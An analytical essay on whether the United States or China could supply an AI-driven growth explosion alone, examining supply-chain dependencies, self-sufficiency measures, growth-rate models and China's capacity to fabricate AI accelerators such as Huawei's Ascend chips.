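# Could the United States or China supply an AI-driven growth explosion alone?

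## What would a country need to make for itself in an AI-driven growth explosion?

An AI-driven growth explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI and robots have replaced most human labour and physical output grows far faster than ever before, doubling in about a year or less. In recent history, countries' output has taken roughly thirty years to double. The United States and China are usually expected to go first because they lead the world in AI. But both import things that such growth would consume in enormous quantities, and it is unclear whether either could sustain that growth if the imports stopped.

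The case for expecting an explosion starts from the fact that ordinary economies can't manufacture workers. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would achieve little, since a second car factory is no use without more workers to run it. Robots that could do the work would remove this limit, because factories can make them. Output could then be invested in more robots and the chips to control them, which would produce more output to invest, so growth would compound. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. He calculates from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output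 roughly every year.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. These factories can reproduce only as a group. A shortage of money probably wouldn't limit their growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that high returns would draw so much outside capital into robots that, at first, only the speed of building them would limit their number. The remaining constraint would be physical inputs, and every country imports some of them.

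In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), researcher Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. He argues that if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a big enough early lead widens by itself. But he also points out that growth models treat output as one number, whereas real growth takes roads, solar panels, robots and chipmaking machines, and no country makes all of them. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, already knows.

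Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss of output. If trade stopped suddenly and output fell to a third of its level everywhere, the leader would still have the larger economy and would still pull away. Being able to survive such a break would also help it negotiate a trade deal that avoids the fall. He finds a gradual decoupling especially plausible, in which the leader's output never drops but grows more slowly for a while than it would with full trade.

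Davidson uses the threefold fall in output as an illustration and does not derive it from any count of missing inputs, but the reply relies on it quite heavily. An economy that doubles every year would recover from a threefold loss in about 19 months, but only if it could keep doubling without the inputs it had just lost. The illustration also assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. If one country lost its supply of memory chips and the other its chip-design software, there is no reason to expect the losses to be equally large or to last equally long.

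Davidson calls the whole post "speculative and tentative", and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026, who expected American growth of about 2.5% a year. Even in a scenario where robots can perform every task in an autonomous factory by 2030, their median growth forecast for 2050 was only 3.5%, with a typical range of 1% to 7%. Some cited slow adoption, and others cited the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories.

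Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, the tasks that people still perform are "weak links" that hold back everything else, so faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They describe these numbers as very preliminary. Binder's answer to the weak links is that if people must still do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical goods and declines to convert them into GDP, because machines would become so cheap that the conversion would mean little. But they still disagree about speed, which matters for trade. An economy growing 3.5% a year takes twenty years to double, which is ample time to replace a foreign supplier. If the economy could double every year,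 a country that took five years to replace a supplier would miss five doublings.

### From ore to accelerator and robot

The "stack" is the set of production layers between raw ore and working AI systems and robots. Most of these layers are needed to make Nvidia's B200, an AI accelerator (a processor built for training and running AI models).

A country would first need minerals, including quartz for silicon and copper for wiring. Manufacturers also melt the silicon in crucibles made with very pure quartz from North Carolina. The country would then need wafers and the chemicals to process them. Refiners purify the silicon, and wafer makers grow it into crystals and slice these into thin discs. Chip plants then treat the discs with special gases, acids and light-sensitive coatings.

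The plants also need chipmaking tools. The hardest to build are the machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that ASML's EUV machines bounce 13.5-nanometre light off extremely flat mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss.

Separately, Nvidia's engineers describe the chip in code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into patterns that can be printed at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The Taiwanese foundry company TSMC makes the two large processor dies in each B200 accelerator. Other plants make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one device.

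*NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chip's two processor dies cost $900 and packaging costs $1,100. Packaging failures add about $1,000 because they ruin both the dies and the memory. For accelerators from four large American designers at the end of 2025, Epoch AI put memory at 63% of component spending, packaging at 15%, processor dies at 13% and auxiliary parts at about 10%. These shares are a poor guide to dependence, because a country that can make every other part of a B200 still cannot make the chip without the $900 of dies.

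Accelerators are installed in servers, which are mounted in racks. An eight-chip server from the generation before the B200 draws about 12 kilowatts, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version of Binder's argument. A data centre with thousands of these servers therefore needs industrial-scale generators or solar panels, as well as transformers and switchgear to deliver the current.

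A humanoid robot uses much of the same stack, but its motors need a supply chain of their own. Its body, like a car's, is mostly steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. For the motors, miners dig up rare-earth ores, refiners separate the metals, and magnet makers turn them into strong permanent magnets, usually of neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers put the magnets into motors, then combine the motors with bearings, gears and power electronics to make actuators, which move the joints. The power electronics use legacy chips, which are older and simpler than anything in an accelerator. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (2026) ranks actuators as by far the largest cost in a humanoid, and their suppliers among the least ready for mass production. Suppliers of batteries and computing parts are readier, because makers of electric cars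 and consumer electronics already buy these parts in bulk. Final assembly puts the actuators, sensors, battery and frame together.

Robots and chips also depend on each other. In Binder's model, the AI that controls a robot runs in a data centre, so every robot needs a share of an accelerator. An automated chip plant needs robots, and many chipmaking tools contain the same rare-earth magnets that robots do. A shortage of either product would soon limit production of the other.

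As of August 2026, neither country had the whole AI supply chain. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, found China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. It found semiconductors dominated by the "G7+", its name for a group comprising the G7, all EU states, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The United States alone has neither ASML's factories nor most of TSMC's, so comparing China with the United States can give quite a different result from comparing it with the G7+.

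### Where a plant stands and who owns it

A country is self-sufficient if it can meet its own needs from plants on its own soil, using inputs also made there. Production counts toward the country where the plant is located, regardless of who owns it. Chips that Taiwan's TSMC makes in Arizona count as American production, and cars that Tesla makes in Shanghai count as Chinese.

GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so spending on imports does not add to it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), found that the American data-centre boom of 2025 added less to GDP than the headline investment figures suggest. American companies design the chips and run the data centres, but most of the fabrication and server assembly happens abroad, so a large share of the spending went on imports.

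Some analysts focus on control. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, defines AI sovereignty as autonomous control over every layer, and considers complete self-sufficiency impossible for nearly all states. Control is a sensible measure while trade continues, since an owner can decide where to expand and whom to supply. It is much less useful once trade stops. Washington could legally require the Arizona foundry's chips to stay in the country, but it couldn't do the same with the output of a factory in Shanghai, even if an American company owned it.

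The definition's second half, about inputs, is needed because location alone can overstate what a country can make for itself. The Arizona foundry is in the United States, but it prints its chips with Dutch machines, and the other layers that supply it may also be abroad. Know-how is also an input, though it is hard to assign to a country. Carpinelli and colleagues stress that a leading-edge plant needs specialised, hard-to-replicate expertise before enough of its chips work to pay for the plant. If the people with that expertise went home to Taiwan, the Arizona foundry might no longer be able to supply good chips.

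### Running, replacing and doubling

How much a country must make also depends on whether it wants to run the machines it has, replace them as they wear out, or double their number every year. People arguing about trade cut-offs often don't distinguish between these goals.

Running chips that are already installed requires the least domestic production. An accelerator in a data centre needs electricity, cooling and occasional repairs, and it keeps computing if imports stop, perhaps for a long time. The blogger Sean Goedecke has collected anecdotal evidence of this. Google has reported eight-year-old accelerators in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server built on Nvidia's A100, a chip that dates from 2020. Owners do sometimes switch off chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre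 (CITP), observes that a chip loses nearly all its value once its power and cooling cost more than its output will fetch. A halt in trade would probably delay that point, because scarcity would raise the price of computing. Keeping a chip plant running is much harder, because it uses up wafers, gases and chemicals every day.

A country would need a steady supply of new machines to replace those that wear out or become obsolete. David Bader, a professor of data science, estimates in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) that about 9% of the graphics processors used for AI fail each year. According to US government figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, industrial equipment in general loses 10–20% of its value each year through wear and obsolescence, while buildings lose only 2–4%.

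Doubling a stock of accelerators every year takes far more production than maintaining it. A country with a million accelerators and Bader's failure rate must make 90,000 a year to replace those that fail. To double its stock each year, it must make 1.09 million in the first year and 2.18 million in the second. A domestic industry that made 200,000 a year could cover the 90,000 replacements twice over, but would supply only 18% of the accelerators needed for doubling in the first year and 9% in the second.

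The same distinction applies to robots that build robots. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model a hypothetical population of humanoids that help to make more of themselves. In its simplest form their condition for self-sustaining growth is

r / δ > 1,

where r is the number of new robots that each working robot produces in a year and δ is the fraction that retires. (The full version also lets productivity change as robots multiply.) Passing this threshold guarantees growth but not fast growth. If a tenth of the robots retire each year and the ratio is 1.1, the population grows by 1% a year and takes about seventy years to double. Doubling every year would require a ratio of nearly eight.

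AI computing power already grows at explosive rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. Some of this growth comes from better chips rather than more of them, and it depends on suppliers in many countries. The number of robots is growing much more slowly, with the most recent doubling taking six years, according to Forethought.

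To keep doubling its accelerators and robots, a country must eventually also double its power supply and the foundries, magnet plants and toolmakers needed to build them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder's model of the transition, finds that the United States makes too little machinery and metal today to double its energy output within two years of full automation, even with full reinvestment and with imports and exports held at existing levels. A country that lost its imports would first have to build plants to replace them, using machinery it would otherwise have used to grow.

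## How is self-sufficiency measured, and what does a missing input do to growth?

The most direct measure of self-sufficiency is coverage, the share of a country's need for an input that its own plants can supply. Calculating it requires knowing how much of each product the country makes and how much it uses. Goujon and colleagues took a simpler approach in Rhodium Group's August 2026 study. They divided the AI supply chain into eight layers and looked mainly at each place's share of world supply.

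Each layer is divided into sublayers, such as chipmaking tools or rare earths, and some sublayers are divided into products. A country's score in each market is its market share multiplied by four, ranging from 0 ("dependent") if it has none of the market to 4 ("dominant") if it has all of it. A sublayer's score is the average over its products, and a layer's score is the average over its sublayers.

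| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (telecoms equipment, undersea cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices (phones, PCs, electric vehicles, drones, robots) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
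| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In semiconductors, the United States scores 0.7 and China 0.6. The other G7+ members together score 2.5, which brings the American side to 3.2, about five times China's score. Most of the lead over China in chips that people usually attribute to the United States therefore comes from its partners. About half of China's score comes from older chips, where it has a large market share. The United States' own score is probably too low, because the semiconductor layer covers tools, materials, older chips, leading-edge chips and memory, but not chip design or design software, where American firms are strong.

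Goujon and colleagues conclude that only China has a credible path to high self-sufficiency across the whole stack on its own. The scores partly support this. China's lowest score is 0.6, while the United States gets 0.1 in both raw materials and devices. Averaged over raw materials, energy, semiconductors and devices, China scores just under 2, the United States 0.4, and the G7+ 1.5. The high American scores are in cloud computing, AI models and software.

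The cloud score also partly reflects ownership. Goujon and colleagues count production where it takes place if they have the data, but for cloud infrastructure they add up each company's capacity and spending. That is presumably why the other G7+ members score 0.0, even though Europe and Japan have plenty of data centres.

### Market share and coverage

A country's coverage depends on its share of world demand as well as its share of world supply, so market share alone can be a poor guide to it. If a country makes a share s of the world's supply of something and accounts for a share d of world demand, its plants can cover at most s/d of its need. A country that makes 10% of world output has more than enough if it uses 5%, but can cover at most a quarter of its need if it uses 40%.

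China, for example, refined 48% of the world's copper in 2025, far more than any other country. But its factories accounted for more than half of world copper demand in 2024, according to Goujon and colleagues, so China probably couldn't refine quite as much as it used.

For a few products, such as industrial robots, Goujon and colleagues also give a country credit for having a large share of world demand, because a big home market speeds up investment and development. This makes sense when judging how competitive an industry will be. But in a measure of self-sufficiency, higher demand should lower a country's score, because the country has to make more robots to meet its own needs.

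Averaging causes a different problem, because it can hide a missing input. The score for chipmaking tools is the average of ten product types, so lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, count for only a tenth of the tool score and a fiftieth of the semiconductor score. A country with half the world market in the other nine types and no lithography would score 1.8 for tools, the same as a country with 45% of the market in all ten. Only the second country could equip a chip plant from its own factories.

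### Scoring each step separately

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, measures each step of the stack separately instead of averaging. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage of the market. One supplier with the entire market gives 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 2,500. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

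| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
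| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| AI models, by use | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

Lithography is the most concentrated step here, although it barely affects Rhodium's semiconductor score. Concentration generally rises back along the supply chain, from finished AI models to tools and minerals.

A high figure does not show which country is at risk, though. The 9,804 for gallium is a serious problem for the United States but not for China. The table also counts suppliers by country for minerals and by firm for most of the other steps. The country count is the relevant one if trade halts, and regrouping firms by country can change the result a great deal. When Akimitsu regroups AI developers this way, their index rises from about 500 to more than 5,500.

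Grouping firms by home country makes memory look more concentrated. Three firms make all high-bandwidth memory, and shares of roughly 57%, 22% and 21% would produce Akimitsu's index of 4,174. Two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so the index by home country would be about 6,600. Goujon and colleagues describe the G7+ as having a monopoly on design software, even though it seems to be the least worrying step in chipmaking, with an index of 2,030. China would therefore be no better placed if it lost access to design software than if it lost access to EUV machines.

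Akimitsu also shows why an input that costs almost nothing can be a chokepoint. A 1% rise in an input's price raises the cost of the final product by 1% times the input's share of that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip 0.9% more expensive, and few buyers would notice. But if there were no gallium to buy, nobody could make the chip. Akimitsu concludes that losing the supply of minerals used in computing hardware would threaten the AI economy, while higher prices for them would hardly matter.

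### The von Neumann growth rate

Market shares and concentration can't show how much a gap in supply would slow an economy. Binder's method, which uses input-output tables, comes closer. These tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, cover the electricity, ore and machining that smelters need. Companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. American officials survey businesses for the main tables every five years and take years to assemble them, so the latest set describes 2017. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection with it of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points.

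In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder turns the American tables into a growth rate. He replaces workers with robots and computing power, and sets household consumption and exports to zero. He then looks for a growth rate g at which, for every product,

output = inputs used up + worn-out capital replaced + g × capital in use.

The last term is the new capital that industries need to grow. There are 400 of these equations, one for each of the 398 industries plus robots and computing, and they must all hold at once. Only one growth rate and one mix of industries satisfy them all with every industry producing something. That rate is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the right proportions.

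To see where the number comes from, suppose an economy has only one industry. For each dollar of output, the industry uses up 40 cents of its own product and spends 10 cents replacing worn-out machines, which leaves 50 cents to invest. If it needs 63 cents' worth of machines for every extra dollar of yearly output, it can grow at 0.50 / 0.63, or about 0.79 a year.

For the actual American tables Binder also gets 0.79, which with continuous compounding means doubling every ten and a half months. The figure assumes $30,000 robots and "emergency" utilisation, in which plants run around the clock as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. At today's operating hours the rate is 0.56. Binder then lowers the emergency figure to 0.70 to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels, and to 0.59 to allow for the time needed to install equipment and put up buildings. If people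 also consumed part of the output, as one standard economic model predicts, the rate would be 0.32 and doubling would take a little over two years.

Measured coverage depends on the mix of industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the American economy now, and primary metals make up 6.7%, compared with 0.6%. A country that can make all the machinery it uses today may still fall far short of what it would need in a growth explosion.

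Binder also recalculates the rate assuming that robots cost ten times as much and that replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing power. Growth at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises to a year and a half. In his later article he writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. That is hard to accept if two countries are racing, because after five years an economy growing at 0.79 would be about 52 times its original size, while one growing at 0.46 would be 10 times. Still, the slower economy would be growing far faster than any large economy ever has.

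### What the tables assume about imports

Binder's equations describe a closed economy, but the United States traded with other countries in 2017. According to a guide from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), its tables of what industries use count imported goods along with domestic ones, and a separate column subtracts the imports. Binder leaves that column out, so his model treats a part that an American factory bought from Japan the same as a part from Ohio.

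If production rises in such a model and imports do not, domestic industries must be making everything extra that would otherwise have come from abroad. *The Fallacy of Using US-Type Input-Output Tables*, by Dietzenbacher, Albino and Kühtz, calls this assumption "heroic" and shows that it leads ordinary forecasts to overestimate how much domestic output will rise. The only valid use the paper identifies is in planning, for instance when a quota stops imports from growing.

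A halt in trade resembles a very strict quota, so Binder's assumption fits. He also has to assume, though, that American industry can make every import, using the same inputs per dollar as American goods in the same category. Whether it can is exactly what is in doubt when trade halts. His model of the transition, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assumes less, because existing trade continues and domestic plants only have to supply the growth.

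Separating out the imports would help, but the official data are not good enough to do it reliably. BEA publishes tables of imported inputs, but it has no figures on how much of each input a given industry imports, so it assumes that every industry using an input imports the same proportion of it. If 40% of the country's supply of a type of chip came from abroad, the tables would show 40% both for a data-centre company that bought only Taiwanese chips and for a carmaker that bought only American ones.

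The industry categories are also too broad. BEA's most detailed tables have 402 industry groups, and EUV machines are grouped with other machinery. As long as American firms make something in that group, the model can expand the group's output, which in the model includes EUV machines. The capital data are coarser, with about 70 industries, so a chip plant is assigned the average equipment needs of a broader group of electronics makers. This probably understates the plant's actual needs.

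Binder's results for other countries show that his method is a poor measure of self-sufficiency. He applied a simpler version, with 45 industries and free labour, to 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Germany came last at 0.39, behind Greece at 0.51. New Zealand got 0.64 and the United States 0.54. This does not mean that New Zealand could sustain an AI-driven growth explosion alone more easily than the United States, because the figures measure how much capital each country's industries use per dollar of output, on the assumption that all the necessary industries exist. China is not among the 18. Binder expects similar results for any industrial economy, and he may well be right about China, but such a result would not show that China can make its own EUV machines.

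### A costly input and an absent one

Binder's framework is more useful when a country can make an input, but only inefficiently. Suppose a country spends 1% of its investment on an imported input that would cost ten times as much to make at home. New capacity that used to cost $1 would then cost $1.09, with 99 cents going to everything else and 10 cents to the input. The country could build less capacity each year, so its growth rate would be divided by 1.09. Binder's growth rate of 0.79 would fall to 0.72, and the doubling time would rise from ten and a half months to eleven and a half.

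More generally, if the input takes a share θ of investment and home production costs k times as much as imports, growth falls from g₀ to

g = g₀ / (1 + θ(k − 1)).

With a share of 1%, home production would have to cost 101 times as much to cut growth in half.

This formula is approximate because it assumes that the economy keeps using all inputs in the same proportions, but it agrees fairly well with Binder's full model. In that model, paying for robots and computing instead of getting labour free lowers the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79, the same effect as making new capacity 7.6% more expensive. If that extra cost were ten times as large, the formula predicts a growth rate of 0.48, and the full model gives 0.46.

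His figures for mining allow a similar test. When the mines that produce copper, nickel, lead and zinc need ten times as much capital, growth drops only from 0.79 to 0.77. When oil and gas extraction needs ten times as much, growth drops to 0.41, because oil and gas already use far more capital. Very inefficient production of an input does little harm to growth as long as the economy spends little on that input.

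Now suppose that nobody in the country can make the input at any price. Its small share of spending is no longer any protection, and growth can continue only until stocks run out. Stocks also run out faster than one might expect, because a growing economy uses more every month. If the country holds enough for T years at the present rate of use, the stock will last

ln(1 + gT) / g

years. At a growth rate of 0.79, a five-year stock would last two years, by which time the economy would be about five times as large. A ten-year stock would last only nine months longer.

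The effect of a missing input depends on how the economy uses it. If chip plants use it up in making each wafer, as they do with chemicals and gases, they have to stop. If the input is a machine, plants that already have one can keep running until it wears out, but the country can't add more plants that need it, so output levels off and later declines.

An input is absent only if nothing else can do its job. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, though it weighs half as much, so a country without copper would mostly face higher costs. Akimitsu finds no comparable replacement for rare-earth magnets or tungsten. He also finds that companies facing high prices usually try to use less of a material before they switch to another. For most of the past five years, copper has cost more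 than three and a half times as much as aluminium. Analysts had expected a mass switch at a ratio well below that, but it has not happened. Losing the supply completely would put much more pressure on companies than high prices do, but they would still need time to redesign their products.

A country that makes a little of an input is therefore in a very different position from one that makes none, even if both import nearly all they use. Suppose two countries each account for a quarter of world demand for an input. One makes 2.5% of the world's supply, enough to meet a tenth of its own need, and the other makes none. They would score 0.1 and 0.0 on Rhodium's scale. If trade stopped, both would face serious shortages at first. But if the first country could double its plants every six months, it would meet its original need in about 20 months. The second would have no plants to copy and nobody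 who had run one, so it would have to learn how to make the input before it could start doubling production.

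## Can each country design and fabricate its own AI processors?

Both countries design AI processors and make at least some of them domestically, so both would have some expertise to build on if imports stopped. American companies have much better designs, but most of their processors come from Taiwan. China has a large foundry company, SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei and others. SMIC fits fewer transistors into the same space than the best Taiwanese plants do, and probably has to discard many more defective chips.

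### Design and design software

Nvidia dominates accelerator design in the United States. AMD is a smaller rival, and Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres. China has at least seven designers. Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX all had chips ready to run a new Chinese AI model on the day of its release in November 2026, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese developers of AI models are moving into chip design too.

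Huawei is the largest of these designers, and its chips are still far slower than Nvidia's. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for running many finished models, Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 2, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's designers are responsible for only part of this almost sevenfold gap. The B300 has two dies of nearly 850 square millimetres each, about the largest that a lithography machine can print, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400, so area alone explains a factor of two. Epoch AI attributes the rest to transistor density, clock speed, power and the layout of the arithmetic units, and density again depends on the foundry. In Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026), also from the Global Times, a Chinese economist similarly says that high-end design has made significant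 progress while advanced manufacturing still lags.

Huawei is further behind in the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. More recently Zhipu, another Chinese developer, ran a model on 100,000 domestic chips in a trial that processed 62 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Chen presents the trial as evidence that domestic chips are becoming usable for training, but the figures seem to describe running a finished model, which is easier than training one.

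The American lead is probably greatest in electronic design automation. Two of the three big suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the third, Siemens EDA, is German-owned but based in Oregon. The United States could therefore meet nearly all of its own needs. Huawei announced in March 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14nm and above. It has since released several 7nm processors, so it must either have better tools now or be using foreign software it already had.

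Losing access to foreign design software might hurt China more slowly than the size of the American lead suggests. China could keep using the software it has already installed, and could copy it freely if it no longer cared about licences. Designers mainly need new versions when a foundry introduces a new process, and SMIC's processes are changing slowly. New versions would become more urgent if Huawei carried out LogicFolding, its plan to stack one layer of logic on top of another, because the software would then have to divide each circuit between layers and check that the result doesn't overheat. Epoch AI lists design software among the things that must improve a good deal before the plan can succeed, and does not expect a stacked Ascend chip before 2030.

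### Printing 7nm chips without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, about 14 times that of EUV, and the best DUV machines can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. The closest lines on a 7nm chip are 30 to 40 nanometres apart. (The "7nm" is only a name and does not measure anything on the chip.)

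Foundries get around this limit by printing a layer in several passes, a method called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the foundry prints every other line and etches it into the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, aligns it with a new mask and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. In another version, the foundry prints widely spaced lines, grows a thin wall on both sides of each and removes the original lines, leaving two lines for each one printed. Doing this twice leaves four. TSMC made its own first 7nm chips with multi-patterning.

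Each extra lithography pass requires more coating, exposing, etching and cleaning. A machine that must expose each layer three times finishes far fewer wafers in a month, so the same output needs more machines. Extra passes also create more chances for dust or a misalignment of a few nanometres to ruin a circuit. If each pass spoiled 1% of the dies, 30 additional passes would spoil about a quarter of them. Going below 7nm takes still more passes, and Goujon and colleagues expect SMIC to lose significantly more chips if it tries.

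SMIC has nevertheless improved its process. Its latest version, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next version to be only 20% denser, and TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030.

Defects matter more for AI accelerators than for phones because the dies are so much larger. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is

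Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these worked, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

This probably explains why Huawei shrank the dies in its recent chips. The Ascend 910C, its main accelerator in 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has dies of about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%.

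The smaller chip has less computing power. Analysts usually measure accelerators in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate the 910C at 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5. Epoch AI's figures put the 950 at only about 0.5, but unlike the 910C, it handles 8-bit arithmetic directly and is faster at jobs that use it. For a country short of good foundry capacity, however, computing power per wafer matters more than computing power per chip. A rough calculation follows.

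| Accelerator | Area of each die | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Accelerators per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, dies from TSMC | 850 mm² | 60 | 67% | 20 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C, dies from SMIC | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 7 | 5 |
| Ascend 950, dies from SMIC | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 25 | 13 |

The share of working dies is an assumption for Nvidia and follows from the phone example for Huawei, so none of these shares is a measurement. With these numbers, Huawei's weaker chip, the Ascend 950, gets more than twice as much computing out of a SMIC wafer as the 910C would, but a TSMC wafer still provides about four times as much as a SMIC wafer. If half of the Ascend 950's dies worked, the TSMC wafer would provide a little under three times as much.

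### How many Ascend chips China could make

Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2027 China could make enough dies for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Ascend chips. The high figure assumes that half of SMIC and Huawei's 7nm capacity goes to Ascend dies and that half of the dies work. The low figure assumes that 25% of the capacity goes to Ascend dies and uses "the most pessimistic" yield. The difference in capacity explains only a factor of two in the roughly fivefold gap, so the pessimistic yield must be around 20%.

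Both ends of the range are consistent with a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month and dies the size of the 910C's. A quarter of that capacity is 150,000 wafers a year. If each wafer held 80 dies and 20% of them worked, that would be enough for 1.2 million chips with two dies each. Allocating half the capacity at the same yield would give 2.4 million chips, and also raising the yield to 50% would give 6 million.

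The allocation is partly a policy choice. Almost all the 7nm capacity that does not go to AI chips makes processors for Huawei's phones, and the Chinese government could sacrifice phone production if it wanted AI chips badly enough. Yield is an engineering problem that a government order would not solve. Capacity is uncertain too. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. At 80,000 wafers a month, the same yields and allocations would give between 1.9 and 9.6 million chips.

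Goujon and colleagues compare their high figure with the 6 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia shipped in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. That number is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025. Nvidia has sometimes counted dies instead of finished accelerators, so the number of accelerators may be nearer 3 million. In that case, China would at best make about twice as many accelerators as Nvidia shipped in those four quarters, but they would provide much less computing power. Six million chips as fast as the 910C would provide 4.6 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million in 2026.

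Huawei's output is much lower than these die counts would allow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, rather than of dies, currently keeps Huawei from finishing more accelerators.

Even that output overstates what China can make for itself. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* called it a misconception in April 2025 that the 910C is made in China, and a later teardown found TSMC dies and South Korean memory inside one. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. By 2026 a few products appeared to be more fully Chinese-made. Ma reports that MetaX's C600 accelerator went into mass production in May 2026 on an entirely domestic manufacturing process, though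 such a process may still use foreign machines. The article doesn't give the chip's speed or the number made.

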